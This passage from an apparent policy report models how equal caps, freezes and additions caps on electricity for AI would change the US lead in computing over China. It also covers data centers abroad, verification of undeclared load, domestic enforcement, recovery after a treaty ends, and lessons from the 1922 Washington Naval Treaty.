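| 15 GW | 15 GW (50%) | Nothing | 6.25 times |
| 5 GW | 25 GW (83%) | 1 GW (17%) | 2.5 times |

A 40-gigawatt cap binds neither country. A 15-gigawatt cap halves US computing, and therefore the US lead, without reducing China's computing. A 5-gigawatt cap binds both countries, so they use the same amount of power, and the United States has 2.5 times as much computing only because its chips do more computing per watt. A lower cap would reduce computing in both countries but leave that ratio unchanged.

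The formula overstates the loss for a country with both old and new chips, because that country would switch off its least efficient chips first. If half of the 30 American gigawatts powered chips twice as efficient as the rest, the United States would lose a third of its computing under a 15-gigawatt cap, not half, and keep a lead of 8.3. China would benefit less from the same choice, since Huawei's newest chips do no more computing per megawatt than its older ones.

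The formula also gives a country's computing at one date only, because a fixed cap allows more of it as chips improve.

### When the cap hits China harder

Suppose that China later has enough chips and electricity to use 80 gigawatts, while the American grid allows only 60. These numbers are invented too, and we still assume American chips are 2.5 times as efficient. Without a cap, the US leads by a factor of 60 × 2.5 ÷ 80, or about 1.9.

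A 50-gigawatt cap would cut China's computing by 30 gigawatts, or 37.5 percent, and that of the United States by 10 gigawatts, or about 17 percent. Both would then run 50 gigawatts, and the US lead would rise to 2.5 times. A 70-gigawatt cap would bind only China and raise the lead to 2.1 times. Either cap would stop China from making up for weaker chips by running more of them.

The general rule takes two lines. Without a cap, the US lead is

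(E of the US ÷ E of China) × (U of the US ÷ U of China)

When a cap binds both countries, each runs C megawatts and the second bracket becomes 1. The cap therefore raises the US lead only if that bracket started below 1, meaning that China's uncapped AI power is larger than that of the US. The same holds for a cap that binds only one country, because that country must be the one with the larger U.

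So the efficiency of each side's chips determines how large the American lead is, but only indirectly affects whether an equal cap raises or lowers it. If Huawei's chips need less power for the same computing, China can run a given amount of computing under a lower cap, and it takes longer to overtake the United States in megawatts.

### Inputs for 2027 and 2030

In the United States, electricity will probably be scarcer than chips by the end of 2027. The AI chips there could already draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the electricity needed for each year's chips grows only about 1.8-fold. On that trend, Nvidia's American sales in 2027 would need 20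 gigawatts and bring the total to 50 gigawatts, while the central estimate of available electricity is 35 gigawatts. If sales stayed at their 2026 level, the total would still pass 40 gigawatts.

The gap between 40 and 35 gigawatts is small, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that some delivered chips are always waiting for installation. A modest shortfall in chip production would therefore be enough to make chips the limit in 2027, though this would hardly change U.

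By 2030 the gap should be much wider. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If 72 percent went to the United States, as in recent years, and each megawatt supported 2,000 to 3,000 H100-equivalents, the American share of that year's chips would need 24 to 36 gigawatts. In the central estimate, American electricity for AI grows by about 15 gigawatts a year.

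Published forecasts for 2030 fall across most of the range of 45 to 130 gigawatts estimated for American supply:

- The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI put American AI power at 5 gigawatts in August 2025 and at possibly more than 50 by 2030, Huq (2025) reports. Their starting figure is only a third of the 15 gigawatts that AI chips in operation needed at the end of that year, so they may have counted more narrowly.
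- CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* cites SemiAnalysis data on more than 80 gigawatts of data centers, not all of them for AI, that could open by 2030 and use over 800 terawatt-hours a year. That would average 91 gigawatts, so the 80 probably leaves out cooling.
- McKinsey's *Powering AI* thinks the power sector could add more than 150 gigawatts of capacity for data centers by 2030 even if their demand is low. If much of it is wind and solar, it would reliably supply far less than that.

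Money looks sufficient for the central American estimate but perhaps not for the high one. Amazon's data center for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, according to Epoch AI, or about $32 billion a gigawatt. At that price, adding 15 gigawatts a year costs $480 billion, and adding 28, as the high estimate requires after 2027, costs about $900 billion. Victoria's *The $700 Billion Problem* says technology companies are willing to spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Some of that will presumably go abroad.

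Further growth would also depend more on borrowing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by five of the largest buyers was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's later case study of Anthropic concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If spending did level off at $700 billion a year, the high estimate for 2030 would drop from 130 gigawatts to about 110.

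China's scarcest input is chips. The chips already in the country and Huawei's expected output could together draw 6 to 10 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Another year of output brings the total for 2027 to 9 gigawatts in the low case, 12 in the central case and 19 in the high case, which uses McGuire's aggressive scenario for Huawei. Smuggling adds only about 2 gigawatts of uncertainty, the gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate.

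China's chip supply for 2030 is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how fast Chinese companies can expand production of high-bandwidth memory. The low case assumes new chips keep adding 3 gigawatts a year. For the central case, Epoch AI considers it reasonable that CXMT could make ten times as much of this memory by 2030 as at the end of 2026. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, output from all Chinese makers grows 18-fold and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Scaling that down to a tenfold increase gives about 8 million, which would need 14 gigawatts at 600 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Adding 3 gigawatts of new chips in 2028 and 7 in 2029 would bring China to about 35 gigawatts. The high case combines the optimistic scenario with Huawei's least efficient chips and reaches 80 gigawatts.

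Even the central case would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger data center cost $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of IT power. That is about $31 billion per gigawatt when the power for cooling is counted. Goldman Sachs expected China's AI providers to invest $70 billion, which would pay for a little over 2 gigawatts. The central case needs almost 8 gigawatts a year after 2027, and the high case needs 20, which would cost more than $600 billion a year. Chinese firms would surely spend more if they could buy more chips, and the state could help, but the high case seems close to the limit of what is possible.

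The American fleet averaged about 760 H100-equivalents of computing per megawatt at the end of 2025, and the calculation starts from that figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold, a gain of about a third per megawatt. The calculation uses a somewhat slower gain for the country as a whole, because tripling power capacity brings in new chips quickly. The figure of 400 for China in 2027 is generous, since Horinger gets about 400 now, including cooling, and should drop to 335 when the hall for Ascend 950 chips opens in early 2028.

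| End of year | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US: power its chips would draw | 40–55 GW | 120–160 GW |
| US: electricity available for AI | 35 GW (30–45) | 80 GW (45–130) |
| **US: uncapped AI power** | **35 GW (30–45)** | **80 GW (45–130)** |
| China: power its chips would draw | 12 GW (9–19) | 35 GW (20–80) |
| China: electricity available for AI | 25 GW (15–45) | 75 GW (30–230) |
| **China: uncapped AI power** | **12 GW (9–19)** | **35 GW (20–80)** |
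| US: H100-equivalents per MW | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| China: H100-equivalents per MW | 400 | 600 |

### Equal caps at different levels

On the central estimates, the US lead without a cap would be 8.8 times in 2027 and 11.4 times in 2030. The table shows how an equal cap would change that lead.

| Year and equal cap | US gives up | China gives up | US lead in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, 30 GW | 5 GW (14%) | Nothing | 7.5 times |
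| 2027, 20 GW | 15 GW (43%) | Nothing | 5 times |
| 2027, 10 GW | 25 GW (71%) | 2 GW (17%) | 3 times |
| 2030, 60 GW | 20 GW (25%) | Nothing | 8.6 times |
| 2030, 40 GW | 40 GW (50%) | Nothing | 5.7 times |
| 2030, 20 GW | 60 GW (75%) | 15 GW (43%) | 5 times |

An equal cap would bind only the United States if it were set between 12 and 35 gigawatts in 2027, or between 35 and 80 gigawatts in 2030. It would have to cut America's AI power by well over half before it reduced China's at all.

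A cap low enough to bind both countries would be severe. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected training a frontier model in 2028 to require a 5-gigawatt data center. One such site would use half of a 10-gigawatt national allowance, leaving the other half for every other AI developer and all AI users.

The result for 2027 holds across the range of estimates. The low American estimate, 30 gigawatts, is well above the high Chinese estimate of 19. Even if Nvidia also sold China 4.5 million H200s in 2027, as in McGuire's case, the high Chinese estimate would rise only to 27.

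The two countries' estimated ranges for 2030 overlap. If the United States were at its low estimate of 45 gigawatts and China at its high estimate of 80, a 40-gigawatt cap would cut China's computing by half and US computing by 11 percent, raising the US lead from a factor of 2.8 to 5. If both countries were at 80, the cap would cut both by half and leave the US lead unchanged. In every other combination of low, central and high estimates, the United States would lose more. The low US estimate reflects slow grid connections, and the high Chinese estimate reflects fast growth in memory production. These causes are mostly separate, so there is no particular reason to expect both outcomes together.

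The size of the remaining lead depends on whether one measures computing or memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output in 2028 to exceed what Huawei can make with Chinese memory by about 100 times in computing but only 32 times in memory bandwidth. If the same proportion held for the chips running in 2030, a fivefold American lead in computing under a tight cap would be only a 1.6-fold lead in memory bandwidth, which often matters more when a model is answering users.

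### A freeze and an additions cap

A freeze would have a different effect with the same inputs. The next table assumes that a freeze or an additions cap starts at the end of 2027, when the United States has 35 gigawatts of AI power and China has 12, and that both countries can replace old chips with new ones within their limits. It shows their positions three years later.

| Limit | US AI power, 2030 | China's AI power, 2030 | US gives up | China gives up | US lead in computing |
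|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 GW | 35 GW | – | – | 11.4 times |
| Equal cap of 40 GW | 40 GW | 35 GW | 40 GW (50%) | Nothing | 5.7 times |
| Freeze | 35 GW | 12 GW | 45 GW (56%) | 23 GW (66%) | 14.6 times |
| Additions cap, 5 GW a year | 50 GW | 25 GW | 30 GW (38%) | 10 GW (29%) | 10 times |
| Additions cap, 2 GW a year | 41 GW | 18 GW | 39 GW (49%) | 17 GW (49%) | 11.4 times |

Which side the freeze binds harder depends on which of the three measures is used. The United States gives up almost twice as many gigawatts, but China gives up a larger share of its computing and falls further behind. Without a treaty, China's AI power would almost triple between 2027 and 2030, while America's would grow 2.3-fold. A freeze takes a larger share from the country that would have grown at the faster rate, which tends to be the one that starts with less.

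This finding is less certain than the one about equal caps. In the low case, China's AI power only about doubles between 2027 and 2030. If American AI power follows its central estimate, the freeze would then cut nearly the same share of each country's projected 2030 AI power.

The additions cap falls between the other two forms, and its effect depends on how strict it is. At 5 gigawatts a year, it restricts the United States more by every measure, because the United States would otherwise add 15 a year and China would add only 3 in 2028. Below about 2 gigawatts a year, it works much like a freeze and increases the US lead. Albert Wenger's proposal doesn't specify a limit, so it could favor either country.

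A loose additions cap might bind nobody at first. According to figures from the research firm Sightline Climate that Victoria cites, 16 gigawatts of American data center capacity was due to open in 2026, but companies will delay or cancel nearly half of it, and only 5 gigawatts was under construction. These figures are secondhand and cover data centers of every kind. If they are about right, an allowance of 10 gigawatts a year would not have affected the United States in 2026.

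### Which input matters most

An equal cap would hit the United States harder if the ratio of American to Chinese uncapped AI power is above 1, and China harder if it is below 1. The table changes one input at a time, from its low to its high estimate for 2030, and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Low estimate | High estimate | Ratio at low | Ratio at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
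| None | – | – | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Power China's chips would draw | 20 GW | 80 GW | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Electricity available for AI in the US | 45 GW | 130 GW | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Electricity available for AI in China | 30 GW | 230 GW | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Power US chips would draw | 120 GW | 160 GW | 2.3 | 2.3 |

China's chip supply affects the ratio most, followed by America's electricity. China's electricity has little effect, even though its range is by far the widest, and America's chip supply has none within the range given. No single change brings the ratio below 1. If China had chips for 80 gigawatts, the central estimate of its electricity supply would limit it to 75.

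If the United States can run 80 gigawatts, an equal cap would bind China harder only once China can run more than 80. To reach that level, China would have to add 68 gigawatts of chips in the three years after 2027, or about 41 million H100-equivalents at 600 per megawatt. At Horinger's cost per gigawatt, that would cost about $2.1 trillion. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make perhaps 20 million H100-equivalents in those years, if its output climbed steadily from 1 million in 2028 to 15 million in 2030.

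If the American grid allowed only 45 gigawatts, the crossover would be far closer. To reach it, China would need 33 gigawatts of new chips, or about 20 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly what the optimistic scenario would provide.

American export policy could also bring the crossover nearer. If Nvidia sold China 4.5 million H200s every year from 2027 to 2030, the chips would need about 32 gigawatts in total. That would raise China's central estimate from 35 to 67 gigawatts, still within its electricity supply, and lower the ratio to 1.2. The sales might not reduce American AI power, since by then the United States would be short of electricity for its chips.

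Without such sales, a reversal looks more likely after 2030 than before. Suppose China had 35 gigawatts at the end of 2030 and the United States had 80. If China then added 30 a year, the middle of the range for the optimistic scenario, and the United States added 15, China would catch up at the end of 2033. This calculation extends two uncertain trends well past the evidence for them, but a treaty meant to last a decade would have to allow for a reversal.

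On the central estimate of Chinese chips, an equal cap would take more from the United States than from China whether or not electricity holds back American AI. If Epoch AI is right that American companies can get the power they need, the United States would run more than 80 gigawatts in 2030, and the cap would take even more from it. If the pessimists are right, the cap would take less from the United States, but still more than from China.

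### The mistake of comparing national grids

Comparing the two countries' electricity systems can easily suggest the opposite, that a limit on electricity would mainly restrain China by taking away its greatest strength. China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, according to a Bloomberg article on Energy Connects. The article presents this rapid building as support for warnings by Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that China's power network will give it a major advantage in AI. Anthropic compared China's 400 new gigawatts with several dozen in the United States.

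But a country loses nothing when a cap rules out electricity it had no chips to use. Doubling the electricity available for AI in China in 2027, from 25 gigawatts to 50, would leave the AI power it could run without a cap at 12 gigawatts, while doubling its chips would raise that to 24. In the United States, electricity is the limit, so more chips would sit in warehouses while every additional gigawatt of grid connections would be used. We should therefore compare China's chips, which could use 12 gigawatts in 2027 and 35 in 2030, with America's electricity, at 35 gigawatts in 2027 and 80 in 2030.

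Comparing only chips also wrongly makes China look too weak to be affected by any plausible cap. A power cap limits electricity use, and weak chips still use a lot of electricity. In 2030 the United States would have more than 11 times China's computing on the central estimates but only 2.3 times as much electric power for AI.

China's grid will matter once chips stop being scarce. If Chinese factories or American exporters supplied enough chips to use 80 gigawatts, China could power nearly all of them under the central estimate of its available electricity. Under the low estimate, it could power only 30 gigawatts of chips, less than it could run under the central estimate of its chip supply. An equal cap of 40 gigawatts would then not constrain China, however many chips it had.

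## Capacity abroad, undeclared load and recovery after a treaty ends

An equal cap would restrict the United States more than China if it covered only the data centers inside each country and both governments obeyed it. But Chinese companies get a large share of their computing from data centers abroad, and American companies are helping to build others in the Persian Gulf. How much each country gives up would depend partly on which country's cap those sites count against.

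### Data centers abroad

Chinese companies rent most of their foreign computing. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that they could rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 0.6 to 1.8 million). A million would need about 1.3 gigawatts if each used as much power as in CoreWeave's fleet. The Institute for Progress expects the rented total to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026) reports that this would be 32 percent of China's computing, up from 23 percent in 2026, and that about two-thirds of it would be in Southeast Asia.

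Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips abroad for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between the sites and China. That seems wrong, since distance matters little for training.

The Gulf sites are still mostly plans. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle and others, as the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished in October 2026. After Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE, officials began planning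 to spread the campus over several sites, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

Chip imports would also limit how fast the UAE campus could grow. The American deal with the UAE allows for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). At 2.5 kilowatts each with cooling, a year's imports would need about 1.25 gigawatts, so filling the campus's 5 gigawatts would take four years.

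### Territory, ownership and use

A territorial rule counts a data center against the country it stands in, so sites in Malaysia or the Gulf would count against neither the American nor the Chinese cap. An ownership rule counts chips against the home country of the company that owns them. It would cover an Amazon data center in Bahrain but miss most of the computing that China rents.

Lowyat.NET's *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips* reports an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought Nvidia chips, placed them in a data center of the Malaysian company YTL in the state of Johor and ran them for Alibaba. YTL denies any part in diverting chips to Chinese customers. Under an ownership rule, such chips would count against Singapore, if it had a cap. If an American company such as Oracle owned the chips and rented them to ByteDance, they would count against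 the United States. Only a rule based on who uses the computing would count the chips in either case against China.

The next table compares the three rules under an equal cap of 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027. It uses the central estimates of 35 gigawatts in the United States and 12 in China, plus 2.3 gigawatts that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rented figure is the power that 2.8 million H100-equivalents would need at the American rate of 1,200 per megawatt. The table also assumes that American companies own and use 5 gigawatts abroad, which is a guess, and that they own none of the chips Chinese companies rent.

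| Rule | AI power used by US companies | AI power used by Chinese companies | US lead in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 40 GW | 14.3 GW | 6.3 times |
| Territory | 15 GW | 12.3 GW | 2.6 times |
| Ownership | 10 GW | 12.3 GW | 1.8 times |
| Use | 10 GW | 10 GW | 2.0 times |

Even without a cap, counting foreign sites lowers the American lead from 8.8 to 6.3, because the chips China rents do three times as much computing per megawatt as those it has at home. The United States does best under a territorial rule, which does not limit its foreign sites, and worst under an ownership rule, which limits those sites but not the ones China rents. China would lose 2.3 gigawatts more under a rule based on use than under either of the others. Chinese companies could reduce the loss by switching off Huawei chips at home and keeping the Nvidia chips abroad.

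A territorial rule would also encourage American companies to ship abroad the chips they could no longer run at home. They could not move everything quickly, because data centers outside the United States and China have a total capacity of about 31 gigawatts, including those not used for AI, according to regional figures in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

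A treaty could limit this movement by requiring companies to keep a minimum share of their computing at home. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, would have required American data center companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States, according to Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*. But with a 50% minimum and a cap of 20 gigawatts at home, American companies could still run another 20 gigawatts abroad.

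Chinese companies' access to advanced computing in third countries now depends on American licenses. A Commerce Department rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere that gives significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. That many chips would draw only about a megawatt. Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia that it is temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

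The forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents dates from before this rule, so it may be much too high. If the United States refuses most licenses, a territorial rule would favor the country more than the table suggests, because only American companies could expand abroad freely. But Chinese companies can still lease data centers inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Under a territorial rule, those data centers would use up part of the American allowance.

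A rule based on who uses a data center would be the hardest to check, because landlords and cloud companies rarely disclose their customers. The investment bank Natixis estimates that 32 percent of data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, but the share could reach 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help. A territorial rule needs no such cooperation from other countries, but it leaves their data centers uncapped.

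### Undeclared load

A hidden data center would not show up in national electricity statistics. The table compares data centers of two sizes with each country's average load, using a round figure for the United States.

| Country | Average load | Share taken by 100 MW | Share taken by 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 GW | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| China | 1,190 GW | 0.008% | 0.08% |

One gigawatt is a smaller share of China's grid than of the US grid, but ordinary changes in the weather would mask it in either country's total load. It would be easier to notice in a small host country. In the UAE, which used 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, one gigawatt is 5 percent of the average load.

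Inspectors would need meter readings from individual sites. In the United States, about 3,000 utilities hold these readings, each for its own customers only, and keep them private. Hourly demand for each grid region is public, as are most air permits and many utility filings. Power from a data center's own turbines may never pass through a utility's meter, so inspectors would also need fuel records for sites with their own turbines.

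Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, supply nearly all customers in China, so the government could check almost any large site quickly. It publishes little that would let outsiders do the same. Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities and estimate the capacity at over 24 gigawatts. The United States would therefore depend more on inspections and intelligence than China, which could check many American declarations from public records.

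Satellite monitoring doesn't require the other country's permission, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts but not below. If a state conceals its sites, they think nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 130 megawatts with the American mix of chips at the end of 2025, or 250 with Huawei chips. A 100-megawatt site is therefore within the uncertain range, while a 1-gigawatt site is far above it.

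An undeclared gigawatt would add more computing in the United States than in China, although American critics may worry most that China would cheat. At the 2027 rates, it would add 1.2 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 400,000 in China. Under a 10-gigawatt cap, it would increase either country's computing by 10 percent.

Better technology can't determine how much cheating is tolerable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty. He also warns that more access gives inspectors more chances to spy. A power cap is better in this respect than a limit on training runs, because inspectors can read a meter without seeing what the chips are calculating. But a detailed record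 of power use could still reveal when a company trains its models.

### Enforcing a cap at home

The federal government has limited control over data centers' electricity. States regulate most retail sales, and FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut power to large loads partly because it intruded on the states' authority. A treaty with implementing legislation would override conflicting state laws, but it would first need enough votes in Congress. Companies would probably still sue, especially for compensation if they had to shut down existing data centers.

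A president who imposed a power cap without Congress would have a weaker legal case for it. The new rule on rented computing shows the risk. The Commerce Department's export bureau had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It then issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. If a court suspended an American power cap imposed without Congress, China would have to decide whether to keep obeying its own.

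Beijing could order the grid companies to disconnect a site, and the owner would have little chance of stopping it in court. But local officials who want investment and tax revenue could undermine enforcement. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, yet Cambridge University researchers estimated that about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining was back in China by early 2022. That estimate relied partly on internet addresses, which can mislead, and mining equipment is easier to move than a large AI cluster. Still, China could exceed a cap by a few hundred megawatts without the central government intending it, and American inspectors might not be able to tell whether the breach was deliberate.

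### Recovery after a treaty ends

If the treaty ended, China would have the electricity to expand but might lack chips, while the United States could buy chips but would have to wait for power. For example, if an equal cap of 20 gigawatts, applied by territory, ran from the end of 2027 to the end of 2030, the United States would have to idle 15 of its 35 gigawatts at the start. China would grow from 12 gigawatts to 20 and stop there. The central estimates for the end of 2030 without the treaty are 80 gigawatts for the United States and 35 for China, so the United States would be 60 gigawatts below its estimate and China 15.

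A new American site takes about 18 months to start operating with its own power plant and 30 months with a grid connection. If companies prepared no sites during the treaty and then added 15 gigawatts a year, they would need five and a half to six and a half years to make up the whole 60 gigawatts.

China can build a 100-megawatt data center in about 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and could build many at once. Producing the chips would take longer. A batch of advanced chips takes roughly half a year to make, so the first new chips would arrive fairly soon. But if China could still produce only 3 gigawatts of chips a year, it would need about five and a half years to add 15 gigawatts. If its memory makers had kept expanding and it could add 14 gigawatts a year, it would need about a year and a half.

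The table shows how stored chips and idle sites would change these times. The rows without stored chips assume that Chinese chip output stayed at 3 gigawatts a year. At that rate China could have stored only about 1 gigawatt of chips during the treaty, so the other rows assume that it made or imported enough to store 15 gigawatts.

| What each country kept during the treaty | US reaches 80 GW | China reaches 35 GW |
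|---|---|---|
| No spare chips or sites | 5.5–6.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Stored chips, no spare sites | 5.5–6.5 years | 1–2 years |
| Sites idled at the start, still connected | 4.5–5.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Stored chips and enough new sites with power | Months | Months |

Stored chips, which a power cap would not limit, would help China more than the United States. They would matter most if China had imported them and could not buy more after the treaty. If its own factories could make 14 gigawatts of chips a year, it would recover about as fast without a stockpile. Idle sites would help the United States, which could restart 15 gigawatts within weeks. But at the cost per gigawatt of Amazon's Indiana site, keeping them ready would leave about $480 billion of buildings and equipment earning nothing. Utilities would also want to sell the unused power to other customers.

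Chips lose value in storage as newer ones become more efficient, and American chips lose it faster than Chinese ones. On the central estimates, the average American chip of 2027 does 40 percent as much computing per megawatt as the average American chip of 2030, while the figure for Chinese chips over the same period is two-thirds. Huawei's slow progress would make an old Chinese stockpile more useful relative to new Chinese chips.

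If China stored chips and the United States kept its idle sites connected, each could be running about 35 gigawatts a year or two after the treaty ended. The American lead would be 5 times if companies had filled the idle sites with new chips, or 3.7 times if they restarted the old ones, compared with 11.4 times at the end of 2030 without a treaty. After reaching 35 gigawatts, the United States would need several more years to build the remaining 45.

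American negotiators could reduce this disadvantage by limiting how many chips each country may store. They could also insist that the treaty let companies keep securing grid connections and building power plants while it is in force.

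## What naval and missile treaties show about unequal building capacity

Governments have bargained over unequal building capacity before, in a 1922 treaty on warships and in the missile agreements of the 1970s. Both times negotiators had to decide how much credit a country should get for weapons it could build but had not finished, and what unit to count in. A power cap would raise the same two questions about data centers and megawatts.

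### The American building program

In 1916 the US Congress approved 16 new capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers by which navies then measured their strength. By 1921, one was complete and 15 were under construction. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) put the money already spent on the 15 at over $330 million. At the opening of a naval conference in Washington that year, President Warren Harding's Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap all 15 if Britain and Japan made cuts too.

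Britain and Japan could not afford to match the program. British output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, and Britain still owed the United States money from the First World War. Japan's naval budget had grown from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of national spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

The United States had the shipyards and the money to win a race, but perhaps not the political support. Woodrow Wilson, Harding's predecessor, proposed more than 50 additional first-line ships in 1919, and voters rejected his agenda the next year, according to the U.S. Navy. Without a treaty, the United States would therefore probably have built a smaller fleet than it could have, and Congress might never have paid to finish some of the ships Hughes was giving up. But Britain and Japan could not count on Congress to withhold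 the money, because 15 hulls were already in the yards.

### Ratios, bases and tons

Hughes proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships, with limits based on each navy's existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. The treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

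Counting unfinished ships helped the United States. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) reports that the Japanese delegation had calculated the ratio of existing British, American and Japanese strength as 147:100:70.5. By that count, the American navy had about two-thirds of Britain's strength, and the treaty raised it to equality. Britain accepted because it expected to finish third in an unrestricted naval race.

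A freeze on AI power would need a similar rule for unfinished data centers. On the central estimates for the end of 2027, a freeze that counted only running sites would hold the United States at 35 gigawatts and China at 12. If it also counted sites due to open in 2028, the limits would be about 50 and 15 gigawatts, and the ratio of US to Chinese capacity would rise from 2.9 to 3.3.

A limit based on existing strength also rewards countries for building before the count. The 1922 treaty set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. A contemporary trade journal, held by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, warned that Japan was building so many of these ships that its share would rise greatly if the next conference also based limits on existing strength. Announcing a freeze on AI power in advance could cause a similar rush, though China could not increase its AI power use much without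 more chips.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of American strength, the minimum its navy thought it needed to win a war in the western Pacific. It accepted 60 percent in exchange for an agreement that the United States, Britain and Japan would not build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. An American fleet fighting near Japan would then have no major bases nearby. Hughes agreed partly because he believed Congress would refuse to pay for such bases in peacetime, The National Interest reports.

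Some naval critics thought Japan had gained more from this trade. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) says the argument over 60 or 70 percent hid Japan's real objective. A country with a low power cap could likewise seek compensation in something the cap does not count, such as stored chips or computing rented abroad.

The negotiators also had to agree on how to measure a ship's weight. They settled on "standard displacement", which included the crew, weapons, ammunition and supplies, but not fuel or reserve boiler water. The United States had objected to counting fuel because its ships had to cross the Pacific, according to Naval Gazing (2018). For example, if a 10,000-ton limit had included fuel, an American cruiser that needed 2,500 tons of it would have had 7,500 tons left for everything else, while an Italian cruiser built for the Mediterranean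 might have needed only 1,000 tons and had 9,000 left.

A power cap has the same problem with cooling. If the cap covered only computing equipment, it would leave out the power used for cooling, as standard displacement left out the weight of fuel, and would favor the country whose data centers need more cooling.

Even with an agreed definition of the ton, fleets of equal size were not equally powerful. By the early 1930s, after a further treaty, the United States and Britain had the same number of capital ships, but the American ones had over 35 percent more heavy guns. Measured by the weight of shells they could fire, the American advantage was only 10 percent, according to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*. The differences between AI chips are larger. A megawatt in the United States already delivers about 1.7 times as much computing as one in China,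 and the gap is growing.

### An unused allowance and a warning about AI

For years the United States built fewer ships than the treaty allowed. The Harding and Coolidge administrations did not try to build up to the limits, according to Columbia University's *The BNY in the Inter-War Era*. In 1927 Coolidge did propose five aircraft carriers and 25 cruisers, but Congress cut the plan to one carrier and 15 cruisers, according to *The Naval Disarmament Treaties*, a forum post. Congress did not pass a law to bring the navy up to its treaty limits until the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934.

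The treaty did bind the United States in battleships. The country was to keep 525,850 tons of capital ships, almost exactly its limit, even after scrapping all but two of the unfinished ships it had offered to scrap. The final treaty let it complete those two. It had room to spare in aircraft carriers, for which the treaty allowed 135,000 tons. Total cruiser tonnage was not limited until 1930, so its shortage of cruisers in the 1920s was entirely its own choice.

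Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, treats this as a warning against any binding limit on AI. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer recognized, so the treaty favored the country most willing to abandon it. The paper recommends that the United States talk to China about AI but not sign any agreement that constrains American development.

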